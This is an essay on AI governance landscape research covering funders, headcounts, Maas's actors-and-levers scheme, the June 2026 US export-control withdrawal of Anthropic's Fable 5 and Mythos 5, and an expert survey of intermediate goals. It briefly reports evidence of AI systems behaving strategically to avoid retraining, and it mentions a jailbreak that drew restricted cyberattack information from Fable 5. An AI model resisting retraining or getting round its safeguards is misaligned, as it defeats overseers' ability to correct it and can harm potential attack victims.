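# Landscape research in AI governance: mapping actors, funding and points of leverage

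## What landscape research asks, and why much of it is not published

AI governance consists of the norms, laws, policies, processes and institutions that affect how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Landscape research describes the actors, money, activities and gaps in that field so that, for example, a funder can decide which grants to make or a founder can choose a project. Many funders of this research are longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Their grants in this area concentrate on transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

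Landscape research aims to answer four questions: who will make the decisions that matter, what those people and bodies can do, who funds which work, and where one more project would change an outcome. The last question depends on the other three. A gap in the field is worth filling only if some actor could use the result, and a gap can persist because nobody could.

*Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), by Luke Muehlhauser, describes a case in which all four questions had answers. Muehlhauser ran the AI governance programme at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on proliferation, and Ash Carter and colleagues wrote a report for it on controlling the arsenal. Shortly before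 publication, the president of the Carnegie foundation arranged a meeting where they presented their findings to two US senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a bill, which Carter helped draft, to fund decommissioning the stockpiles. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. The two senators had the power to decide, their tool was legislation, the two foundations paid, and the added project was a report and a briefing.

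However, Carter later said that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme. The report may have improved or hastened a bill that was coming anyway, and even decades later it is hard to say by how much. Funders working on AI have to estimate this kind of effect in advance.

*AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, by Michael Dickens, is a more recent example. Rethink Priorities, a think tank that does research for funders and nonprofits, commissioned a broad review to identify neglected projects. Dickens had three months and narrowed the review to advocacy about extinction risk from AI and how animals would fare after transformative AI arrives. The report lists 77 organisations and ends with four favoured projects, including drafting legislation and talking to policymakers about extinction risk. Its argument for advocacy is that the work is neglected, meaning that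 it receives little money or effort relative to its importance. Dickens cites Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that the field has three governance researchers for every governance advocate.

The threefold ratio comes from a rough count of job profiles. It may well point in the right direction, but a funder should not rely on its exact size. The report's executive summary, which Rethink Priorities' staff prepared, puts funding for implementation at less than a tenth of funding for research, but in the body Dickens admits making no serious attempt to estimate how the work divides between technical research and policy or advocacy. Dickens also has no background in policy, and spent an hour on some topics that could have filled a doctoral thesis. Readers can judge how far to rely on these estimates because the report is public and Dickens is frank about its limits.

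### From strategy research to implementation

*The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Sam Clarke, 2022) arranges the work of the field's longtermist part along a spectrum from foundational to applied. Strategy research, at the foundational end, tries to identify high-level goals that would clearly raise the odds of a good outcome from advanced AI if achieved. Tactics research looks for plans that would help achieve those goals. For instance, if the goal is to weaken the incentive for developers to race each other, one plan is a mechanism for distributing the benefits of AI widely. Policy development turns the plan into a request that an official could act on, down to the exact wording, because one subtle loophole can make a regulation useless. Advocates then work out who should make the request, to whom, and when. In the implementation stage, civil servants or company staff carry out the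 policy. Clarke treats field-building, such as fellowships and introductory courses, separately because it aims to enlarge and strengthen the group of people who do the other work.

Landscape research belongs mostly near the strategy end of the spectrum. Clarke calls strategy research targeted when the researcher knows which larger question it will help answer, as when someone estimates the computing power of the human brain to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. Research is exploratory when the researcher expects the findings to help with several important questions without knowing which, as in a study of China's industrial policy. Clarke also counts the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's (CSET) mapping of the semiconductor supply chain as strategy research. CSET is a Washington think tank whose other work sits further along the spectrum.

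Such facts can change which goals make sense. If AI progress comes as a sudden jump, only a few actors will have very powerful systems, and most of the value of governance will come from influencing them. If transformative AI is close, slowly building a large field of experts looks less promising.

Advocates spend much of their time in meetings, where they learn who has authority over a policy, what that person cares about and what other players want from the policy. This landscape knowledge is very useful, but the people who have it have little reason to publish it.

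Clarke's guess that around 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for its very long-term effects is now out of date. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the non-technical side of AI safety, which includes policy, governance and advocacy, has about 500 full-time equivalents in 49 organisations. The same author had estimated about 100 in 2022.

These numbers do not form a single series, because Clarke counted people by motive and the newer count goes by employer. The newer count includes 50 people at the European AI Office and 25 at the UK's AI Security Institute, whatever their reasons for working there. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which the count lists at 25, replied that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of transformative AI. The count's author guessed each organisation's figure intuitively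 after looking at its team page, LinkedIn and its publications.

The growth figures do not fit together well either. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts growth in non-technical work at about 30 per cent a year. Working back from 500 at that rate gives roughly 230 people in 2022, more than twice what the author estimated at the time. A good part of the apparent fivefold rise must therefore come from counting more organisations. The field has certainly grown, as more than 300 researchers now list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar, against 45 in 2022. But nobody has a firm figure for something as basic as its size.

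### Three bottlenecks

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015 and soon had trouble deciding what to fund, because it was unsure which intermediate goals to pursue. These are goals more specific than "reduce extreme AI risk" but less specific than a particular project. For example, Muehlhauser explained in 2020 that tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or might increase it by favouring development in states with lower safety standards. Doubt about whether achieving a goal would do good or harm was often enough for Open Philanthropy not to pursue it.

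In 2021 Muehlhauser described three bottlenecks that kept the foundation from spending as fast as it wished. One was a shortage of people. Muehlhauser estimated from a survey of effective altruists (members of a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good) that the world had a few thousand committed longtermists, and only a small share of them had the skills or the interest for AI governance. Another was a lack of strategic clarity about which goals would help, which made it hard to commit money and people to them. The third was the difficulty of defining research projects that would clarify the choice of goals and could be delegated to researchers who did not themselves think in longtermist terms. Occasionally this was because the project involved dangerous information, but more often it was because people approach a question differently depending on which outcomes they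 have in mind.

Each bottleneck makes the others harder to solve. With clear goals, the foundation could have paid anyone who pursued them effectively, longtermist or not, and the shortage of people would have mattered much less. But it needed research to develop those goals, and few longtermists were available to do that research, which outsiders could not easily take over. Most of its governance grants went to people who, as far as Muehlhauser knew, were not sympathetic to longtermism, and good grants of that sort were hard to find because the goals were unclear.

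Muehlhauser had by then spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people in the field, and reported very little consensus on which goals would do more good than harm. They also disagreed about more basic matters, such as whether faster AI progress makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely. They may have agreed less than they had a few years earlier, partly because there were more of them. Grants did not require consensus, but Muehlhauser took its absence as a sign that the questions were hard to settle on the evidence, and harder than the equivalent questions in the foundation's work on pandemics.

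The foundation's view has since become firmer. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen describe wider agreement about the worst risks and the first experimental evidence for some of them, such as AI systems that behave strategically to avoid retraining. The work they value now includes quite specific policy proposals, such as requiring safety practices of large AI developers. They still report substantial disagreement among experts about how different policies would affect risks and benefits, so they try several approaches and adapt.

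Researchers disagree about how much clarity is needed before acting. In 2021 Muehlhauser advised longtermists to spend many years building skills and credibility so that they would be well placed once the right goals became clearer. He guessed that the decisive period, if it fell before 2100, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. The start of that range has already passed. Dickens thinks the patient approach would be ideal with ten or twenty years to spare, but expects that by the time researchers agree on how to govern AI, it will probably be too late to use the answer. On this view, imperfect laws are tolerable because legislators can amend them. Clarke is more cautious and warns that a badly chosen policy could constrain later ones. Much of the dispute depends on how soon transformative AI will arrive and how easily a bad law can be undone. Landscape research can help more with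 the second question.

### Work that outsiders could not find

Muehlhauser warned that several people, himself included, had tried to clarify the field's intermediate goals without obvious success. One reader, who had experience of helping governments with long-term decisions, was astonished by this, because as far as the reader could tell, almost nobody had worked on the problem. The reader thought a serious attempt would have left traces, such as a list of plausible goals, scenario planning or tabletop exercises, and had seen very little of the kind. While considering a research project, the reader had also asked people at several institutes, including CSET and the Centre for the Governance of AI, about gaps in the field. They had repeatedly answered that nobody was doing this work and that it was a task for some other organisation.

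Muehlhauser replied that little such work goes on at any one time, but that people had done a fair amount of it over the years without making it public. He said it had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already lean towards its conclusions. The reader had proposed one goal that seemed safe, which was to equip influential actors to make good decisions about AI. Muehlhauser answered that specialists disagreed even about that. Some doubters thought it would do harm, and others thought it would not matter much.

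Both may have described accurately what they had seen. The reader also suspected that they meant different things by "setting goals", which could explain part of the gap. But much of the gap seems to come from their different access to information, since a programme director at the main funder receives documents that a newcomer does not know exist.

Landscape research is called semi-private when researchers share it with selected readers, on request, or under conditions on quoting and passing it on. Many people may have read it, and it is not secret in the way a classified report is. But it is not available anywhere a stranger could come across it.

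Unpublished landscape research is most commonly a draft that circulates among colleagues. The forum thread *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs* began when a contributor noticed that draft articles on AI safety often drew about ten times as many comments in private as a typical post on a specialist public forum, some of them from people who almost never took part in public. Other landscape research is done under contract. Open Philanthropy, for example, recommended a $612,185 contract with Rethink Priorities for research on AI governance that might inform Open Philanthropy's grantmaking strategy. It published a page about this contract but says it typically doesn't do so for contractor agreements, so outsiders may find no record that anyone commissioned such research.

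A report can also be easy to obtain but come with conditions. In late 2022, Rethink Priorities asked specialists about 53 possible intermediate goals in a survey commissioned by Open Philanthropy. The list of goals was very close to the one Muehlhauser's critic had looked for and not found. The March 2023 announcement of the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* contained no results. Readers had to request access to an online folder even to see the summary. Rethink Priorities said it expected to approve every request, and it asked readers to follow a policy on sharing the contents.

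A reader who asked why the findings were not simply in the post was referred to the sharing policy, which gives the reasons, and told that staff had approved all requests, generally within a day. Rethink Priorities later opened the folder to anyone with the link. The staff member who announced the change said it was made because of a different sense of the risks and benefits, and because the folder had apparently reached the maximum number of people it could be shared with individually. The sharing policy stayed in force, and the Rethink Priorities website still has the old instruction to ask for access.

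If nobody was going to refuse a request, the request form probably just slowed the report's spread. It gave the think tank a list of who had the report, showed each reader the conditions, and kept the findings out of search results and casual quotation. These protections were modest, and demand for the report was nearly enough by itself to end them.

### What restriction protects and what it costs

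Some findings could help the wrong people. For example, a study that shows where a supply chain is weakest is as useful to a saboteur as to a regulator. This is the most serious reason for withholding research, but probably not the most common one, since Muehlhauser mentioned such hazards as the obstacle in only a minority of the projects that were hard to outsource.

A more ordinary reason not to publish is political. Berger and Oehlsen want work on AI safety to remain bipartisan in the United States, and they note that many safety efforts now face a new and well-financed opposition. A memo on which legislators might be open to persuasion, and by whom, would be awkward in an opponent's hands even if it were entirely fair. Publishing can also harm relations with the people described, who, unlike the subjects of most research, may read it and then decide whether to keep talking to the researchers.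 A think tank that depends on meetings with a ministry will hesitate to publish its opinion that the ministry does not understand the technology.

Candour is another reason to keep work private. *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs* is the best evidence for this, although the thread concerns AI safety drafts in general. Some people who represent an organisation did not want to go on record with a passing thought. Others feared that the public would seize on a loose phrase and miss the point, or said that polishing a comment for strangers took three to five times as long, so they often did not write it. One contributor defended private drafts because they let writers choose the best critics and make embarrassing mistakes without a permanent record, and thought it sensible to share rough work with a small circle and finished work with everyone.

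Finished work often goes unpublished. Participants in the same thread mentioned drafts that came out much later or never, and objections that authors left out because they disagreed with them or had no room. The defender suggested that critics could repost their private comments in public, but another contributor answered that in practice people do not.

Restricting a report limits outside checking, which exposed two errors in the headcount described earlier. Soon after *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* appeared, a reader noticed that it listed Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other, and the author removed the duplicate. Another reader, who had been in the field in 2015, thought the figure for that year much too high, and the author agreed and explained which assumption had caused it. Both readers were strangers who helped without pay. A restricted report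 gets corrections only from the people its authors thought to ask, who are likely to share many of the authors' assumptions.

The same weakness affects the unpublished work on intermediate goals. Muehlhauser said it had failed to persuade people who were not already sympathetic. The arguments may have been poor, or the questions may have no convincing answer yet. Someone who cannot read the documents cannot tell which, and may spend a year repeating the work. Matthijs Maas's *Advanced AI Governance* (2023) collects the field's literature in one place, partly to reduce such repetition.

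Access is also unequal, which troubled even those who liked the system. Its defender in the thread said the biggest risk was that people who would benefit from a good circle of critics might never get into one, and hoped insiders would notice promising outsiders through their public posts. Another participant had seen two or so important drafts only after hearing about them by accident and asking for an invitation, and worried that one foolish comment would end the invitations. Muehlhauser advised would-be strategy researchers to discuss the issues in depth with veterans and to work inside a government or a leading AI company first. This is probably good advice, but it means that newcomers depend on access to people who already have the relevant knowledge.

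Keeping this research private can also create suspicion, which is harder to measure. A group that studies who holds power over a technology and shows the results mainly to its friends and funders should expect others to wonder what it is planning. Critics will tend to imagine something worse than the actual contents, which in many cases are probably a cautious memo and a spreadsheet. Publication would not satisfy all of them, but it would let them dispute specific claims.

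The best available figure for how much research is missing is a guess, since nobody can count documents they have never seen. Maas mostly left out unpublished and unfinished work, and estimated that the review captured at best about 70 per cent of the research on many of its questions, and likely less. Some of the shortfall must come from the subject's breadth and how fast it moves. The estimate still carries some weight because Maas had just tried to read everything. A funder who finds a gap in the public literature should therefore ask around before paying anyone to fill it, although asking may not be enough. Muehlhauser's critic asked at several of the field's best-known institutes and still got the wrong answer.

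## Classifying actors, levers and pathways to influence

Anyone measuring influence over AI first has to decide what counts as an actor and what counts as influence. Matthijs Maas attempted this for the whole field in *Advanced AI Governance*. The review measures very little, but it sorts the literature, which fills nearly 800 notes, under three broad questions: what the problem is, who could address it and with what tools, and which policies they should adopt.

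One reason to make such broad lists is to remind specialists of options they often overlook. CSET's *The Policy Playbook* warns that researchers, analysts and officials fixate on the policy levers they prefer. For example, a specialist in liability law will tend to propose liability rules, and a chip specialist controls on chips.

### From strategic parameters to pathways

Maas begins with strategic parameters, the features of the world that largely determine what kind of problem governing advanced AI is. Technical parameters cover when advanced AI will arrive, whether its abilities will grow suddenly or gradually, and how hard it is to make it do what its designers intend. Deployment parameters cover who will build and use it, which depends on factors such as where the chips and researchers are and how cautious the developers are. Governance parameters are the conditions under which rules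 could work, including what officials believe about AI, which existing laws apply to it, and whether the state can enforce new ones.

A key actor is a person or body whose decisions will significantly shape the outcomes of advanced AI. First-order actors do this directly, and second-order actors do it by strongly affecting other actors' decisions. For example, a company that chooses whether to release a model is a first-order actor, and a ministry that can forbid the release is a second-order one. Maas's list has seven groups and is deliberately broad. It includes OpenAI, the Dutch firm ASML (which makes the machines that print advanced chips), China's State Council, the code-sharing site GitHub and the film industry, and it leaves room for leading developers not yet publicly known.

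Maas calls a key actor's choice to use a lever a key decision only if it directly affects whether advanced AI turns out well and is hard to reverse. A lever is a tool a key actor can use to change the outcome itself, a strategic parameter, or another key actor's choices. A company board that pauses dangerous research acts on the outcome. A government that pays for safer designs changes a technical parameter, and campaigners who organise a boycott try to change a company's choices.

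A pathway to influence is a means by which someone else, who need not be a key actor, gets a key actor to use its levers in a certain way or not to use them. The table gives a few of Maas's entries.

| Key actor | Some of its levers | Some pathways open to others |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Safety evaluations, limits on access to a model, a pause in research | Regulation, pressure from employees, rules in the company's charter |
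| Legislature | Licensing regimes, bans, liability law | Advocacy while a law is in preparation |
| Government executive | Executive orders, export controls, nationalisation | Close advice to officials, usable technical information, persuasive narratives |
| Court | Rulings that extend existing law to AI, review of drastic executive action | Legal scholarship, seminars for judges |
| Standards body | Technical safety and reliability standards | Experts who take part in the drafting |

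The same measure can be listed as both a lever and a pathway. Regulation, for example, is a lever for a parliament and a pathway for anyone who wants to change how a company behaves. An entry therefore makes sense only if the researcher states whose tool it is and whose behaviour it should change.

Maas also uses the term "decision-relevant assets" for the resources people bring to a pathway, such as technical findings, contacts or a persuasive story. A policy product is an asset that consists of a specific proposal someone can put to a key actor. When Carter and colleagues briefed the two senators on the Soviet arsenal, the meeting was the pathway and their report was the policy product.

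### Why people choose different actors from the same list

Maas warns that the importance of each actor "differs hugely between worldviews and approaches". Expectations about the speed of AI progress are the clearest example. A researcher who expects a sudden jump that leaves only a few actors in control of very powerful systems should study the leading developers' boards, their security and safety staff, and the few officials who could reach them at short notice. In that scenario, technical standards might arrive too late to matter because they take a long time to negotiate.

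If abilities instead grow gradually and spread widely, many firms will have comparable systems. Persuading one of them to hold back then achieves little, because its customers can go elsewhere. Actors who can bind the whole market become more important. Regulators can do this by law, and standards bodies can do it by defining what compliance means, which is why Maas lists the European organisations that write standards for the EU's AI Act. Large buyers can use their contracts. A government that requires safety tests from every supplier may change the behaviour of firms it has no other power over.

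Which actors seem most important also depends on where people think the danger comes from. In *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, Clarke reasons that if most of the extreme risk comes from AI agents with the wrong goals, governance should focus on the first developers to build them. Someone more worried about criminals or hostile states would focus more on cloud computing companies, which can check who their customers are.

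Listing every actor only postpones the judgement about which ones matter most, since nobody has time to influence them all. A reader given a short list of important actors can ask what speed of AI progress and what kind of danger would justify the choice.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The events of June 2026 are a good test of the scheme. On 9 June Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released Fable 5, a public version of its more restricted Mythos model with added safeguards against use for hacking. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

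In Maas's terms, Anthropic was a first-order actor and the Commerce Department, under its secretary Howard Lutnick, a second-order one. The lever was export control, the power to require a licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreigners. In his letter, Lutnick cited as his reason the risk of the models being used by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He relied on a 2018 law that lets the department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters the department had never used this power.

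Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why it is doubtful that the lever legally reached this far. The department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, yet the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere. The department also had to show that Anthropic was exporting something. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as an export. But someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or source code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release.

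The essay also considers the department's possible reply that access might amount to a transfer, because a rival can send a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has complained of such extraction by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer missing from Maas's 2023 list. But the rule on releases to foreigners in the United States exempts compiled software, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If the risk of reconstruction does not make compiled software a controlled release, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make access to a model one. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was less sceptical, and in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) he called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky.

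The letter, which threatened criminal and civil penalties, still worked as a lever. Anthropic complied the same day while disputing the grounds. A list of a government's legal powers will leave out this kind of influence, because a company may obey an order that a court would later strike down.

What prompted the department to act is less clear. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* reconstructs the events from reports in several American outlets. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, and used a series of prompts to obtain restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable 5. Amazon raised its concerns with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. Officials then spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that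 the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company suddenly got 90 minutes to take the model down. The order followed on Friday evening.

On this account, the pathway was one that Maas lists, supplying usable technical information to the executive. But one source said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion, in which case officials had started the exchange themselves. Officials also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had used the same bypass, but the evidence was unclear, and Anthropic said nobody had raised it with the company. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully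 autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Transformer wrote in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that it was hard to tell whether the order was motivated by concern for safety or dislike of the company.

These explanations could all be partly true, but they have different implications for anyone hoping to influence the next such decision. A think tank with good testers might use the same pathway if Amazon's finding was decisive, but a better test report would have changed little if the quarrel was what mattered. The timing suggests that Amazon's warning was at least the trigger. A person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, so something seems to have changed officials' minds within days. This does not show that officials would have treated another company the same way.

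People used several pathways to get the order reversed. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter, Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, and the firm Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. On 26 June the government agreed to let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on how it releases these and future models. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each effort contributed.

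By Maas's definition, a key decision is hard to reverse, but the government reversed this order within three weeks. The agreement about future models may last much longer. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. The government's key decision was probably to give itself a say over releases, and it used the order to put that into effect.

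Maas's lists had most of the components. They include export controls among the US government's levers, "software export controls" among policy proposals, and judicial review of drastic executive action. Maas noted as a precedent that the United States once controlled encryption as a weapon and relaxed the rules in the 1990s, partly because of open-source software. The lists also name Anthropic as a leading developer and Amazon as both a cloud provider and a large technology company that might do more AI research.

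The lists omit the combination seen in this case. Nobody reading them in 2023 would have learned that, a day after a warning from a cloud provider, a government could use a trade power to issue an order about foreigners that would remove a product already on sale from everyone in the world. The scheme also has no obvious place for a government's relations with one particular company, which may have mattered a great deal.

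Classification helps locate the disagreement between Anthropic and officials over withdrawing Fable 5. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws without any bypass. If so, the withdrawal hindered defenders much more than attackers. Officials acted as though Fable 5 offered something that other models did not. The two sides disagree about how widely a dangerous ability has already spread, and therefore about whether controlling one developer is worth the trouble.

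### Who decides in an "AI crunch time"

In 2021 Muehlhauser used the phrase "AI crunch time" for a period of one to 20 years, most likely two to 15, he thought, in which people might make the decisions that matter most for transformative AI. He guessed that many of those decisions would come from technology and national security policymakers in the United States, China and a few other places, from leading AI firms with access to very large computing resources, and perhaps from a few chip firms. He offered these guesses as career advice and did not argue for them. Nobody can yet say whether 2026 falls in such a period, but we can compare his list with who is making large decisions about AI now.

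The guess fits American policymakers best. Shortly before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI which, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out, states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing of AI models. Officials then stopped the distribution of two models, even though there was no licensing law. In early August the administration reportedly finalised a voluntary framework for the most advanced models and declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a government that shapes the industry case by case, without clear rules. Where rules are unclear or secret, the views of individual officials matter more.

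Muehlhauser's guess about AI firms got the category right but was less accurate about the names. The examples were Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but the developers at the centre of the June events were Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon's role was to report a problem with another developer's model.

Chip firms have exerted influence mostly by petitioning governments, whatever power they derive from being chokepoints in the supply chain. Muehlhauser's examples included the manufacturer TSMC, ASML and the British startup Graphcore, but not Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. In December 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, discussed export restrictions with Trump and Republican lawmakers in the same week that Amodei was in Washington arguing for strong controls. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) describes this as a lobbying battle between chip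 suppliers and model developers. The US government had recently granted Nvidia's request to resume sales of its H20 chip to China in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue.

China's influence is harder to judge from these events. Its government does affect the chip trade by pressing for the use of local suppliers, which limits what Nvidia can gain from American permission. The guess seems to overstate the other jurisdictions' influence, at least for June. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, yet the American order cut off British users along with everyone else. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, complained that the order even stopped Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*.

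Overall the guess has held up, but it was not very risky, because it named groups that already had a great deal of power in 2021. It would have failed only if, say, universities, standards committees or small open-source projects had become decisive. Testing it mainly on an American intervention also favours American officials. The guess was specific enough to help someone choose between a career in government and one in an AI company, but too coarse to identify the Commerce Department, Anthropic or Nvidia.

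### Other ways to divide the field

Clarke suggests dividing the field by kind of intervention. Some people try to make existing policy discussions more sensitive to extreme risks, while others propose new tools such as international standards, try to get governments to fund safety research, or try to change how companies behave. This division suits funders, since applicants usually ask for money for a particular kind of work, but it can hide that two quite different projects depend on the same official.

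Researchers can also divide the field by place. Clarke's hubs are the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington, the UK, the EU and China. People in the Bay Area were on average more focused on AI with the wrong goals, while those in the UK worried about a wider range of sources of extreme risk. If beliefs vary by hub, a funder who knows people in only one will hear a narrow range of opinion and may mistake it for agreement. Researchers can also group work by theory of victory, a complete story of how humanity successfully gets through the arrival of advanced AI, and can ask specialists which of these stories they believe.

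*A Map to Navigate AI Governance* (2022) divides the field into 17 activities, from big-picture research to evaluating a policy after it has taken effect, and marks the authors' confidence for each as high or low. It draws on experience in the EU, the United States, France and international organisations, and on dealings with AI developers.

The map connects these activities into three routes. In company self-governance, employees or investors form a coalition within a firm to change its policies. In industry-wide self-governance, several firms agree on a norm or standard that each adopts. The longest route is hard governance. It starts, like Clarke's spectrum, with research, recommendations and advocacy, which lead to a statute. Regulators then write guidance and may ask a standards body to supply technical detail. Inside the company, compliance staff interpret the requirements, executives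 adjust their strategy, quality staff change the tests, and managers change developers' daily work. Inspectors check the resulting records, and a few years later somebody may evaluate whether the policy worked.

Maas covers more actors and tools, but the map is better for finding bottlenecks because it shows the order in which steps usually have to happen. A funder can see, for example, that a good recommendation achieves nothing if nobody lobbies for it, or that companies can't follow a new law until there is a standard.

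In June 2026 the US government skipped nearly all of these steps. There was only a letter and a shutdown the same day, with no new statute, public guidance or technical standard. The map lists the relevant areas, "military and national security" and "supply chain and trade" (which includes export controls), among five that it leaves undeveloped, either for lack of knowledge or because the subject was too specific for an overview. Someone who remembered the 17 activities but forgot this caveat would have missed the route the government took.

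Categories also affect what people can find later. Digital Policy Alert's database entry *United States government adopted export control directive* (2026) classifies the withdrawal as international trade and as an export ban. The classification is accurate, but someone searching the database for licensing rules could easily miss the entry.

### What a list leaves out

A list of levers shows what is possible, but not how likely anyone is to use each lever, how much difference it would make or what it would cost. Maas acknowledges this and presents the policy proposals without comparing or ranking them. The list of American levers includes export controls, visa vetting, secrecy orders and the nationalisation of companies, without distinguishing those a president could easily use from those that would be harder to use.

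The few numbers in the review can mislead. Maas gives Intel 62 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the type of chip that developers use to train AI, and Nvidia 20 per cent. Those shares make sense only if they cover all graphics chips, including the basic ones in ordinary computers. A reader who took them as a measure of importance for advanced AI would wrongly conclude that Intel matters more than Nvidia.

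*AI Policy Levers*, an earlier survey of American levers from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives each lever's legal basis and past uses, then assesses how plausible it is that the government would apply it to AI. This makes it much more useful than a bare list. But legal plausibility is only one factor in whether a lever gets used, since the June order rested on a contested reading of the law and still took two models offline. Estimating the likelihood of that order would also have required knowing how willing officials were to act and how ready the company was to resist, and such knowledge needs updating whenever the officials change.

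The harm a lever causes matters just as much. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, all of whom lost access because of what the company considered a narrow flaw. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government uses such blunt tools because it has no trusted process for evaluating the risks of advanced models and no proportionate remedies. An unweighted list of levers makes this gap hard to see, because a government with twenty ways to stop a model and no way to get a single fault corrected would look well equipped.

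To turn a list into a ranking, a researcher has to estimate how likely an actor is to face a certain decision, how much a given pathway would improve what the actor does, and how much that improvement would matter. The expected benefit is roughly the product of these three estimates, which the researcher can then compare with the cost of the work. The errors multiply too, so if each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction, enough to reorder most lists of projects.

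A classification can also be wrong about whether a lever's effect is good or bad. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is fair, clear and based on technical facts, but it opposed the block it actually got. A funder who spent years helping the government gain this power might have had equally mixed feelings about its first use.

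## Expert surveys: which goals do specialists want funded?

Asking specialists about each option on a list is a quick way to rank the options. Open Philanthropy commissioned a survey of this kind from Rethink Priorities, which invited 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance in October and November 2022. Of those invited, 107 responded. The full report circulates under conditions on sharing, but Michael Aird, one of its authors, described the main results in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*. He thought respondents had each spent several hours on the questions.

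### What a rating measures

Respondents rated each of the survey's 53 intermediate goals from -3 to +3, based on how worried or excited they would be if Open Philanthropy spent $5 million a year on it for at least five years. The scale included negative values because of sign uncertainty, the doubt about whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. A scale of importance would not have let respondents indicate that they expected a goal to do harm.

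Each score combines judgements about how much good the goal would do, how much $25 million would help achieve it, and how likely the attempt is to backfire. A goal might get +1 because it is valuable but nearly hopeless, or because it is easy but minor. Reducing the odds of conflict between great powers was among the highest-rated goals, yet Aird thought extra effort would probably achieve little, because the goal is hard to achieve and many people already want it.

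The question also specified who would spend the money. Respondents could assume that Open Philanthropy would choose projects with its usual care, and Aird thought they probably expected many other people to do harm by pursuing the same goals. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an inexperienced founder should pursue the same idea. Respondents were also judging funding, and some goals can absorb new people more easily than new grants.

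Respondents also rated the robustness of each answer, meaning how likely a fair amount of further research or debate was to change it. These ratings help because very different opinions can produce the same average. If half the respondents score a goal +2 and half -2, the average is zero, just as it is when nobody has a view. The spread of the scores shows whether people disagree, and the robustness ratings show how settled each person's opinion is.

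### What respondents favoured

Aird named five goals from the top group:

- improving the security and monitoring of very large computing clusters worldwide (the linked banks of AI chips that developers use to train the most advanced models)
- convincing more people at leading AI companies in democracies that very advanced AI poses severe risks
- increasing US or UK government spending on security features in AI chips
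- improving coordination between the leading companies
- reducing the odds and intensity of great power conflict

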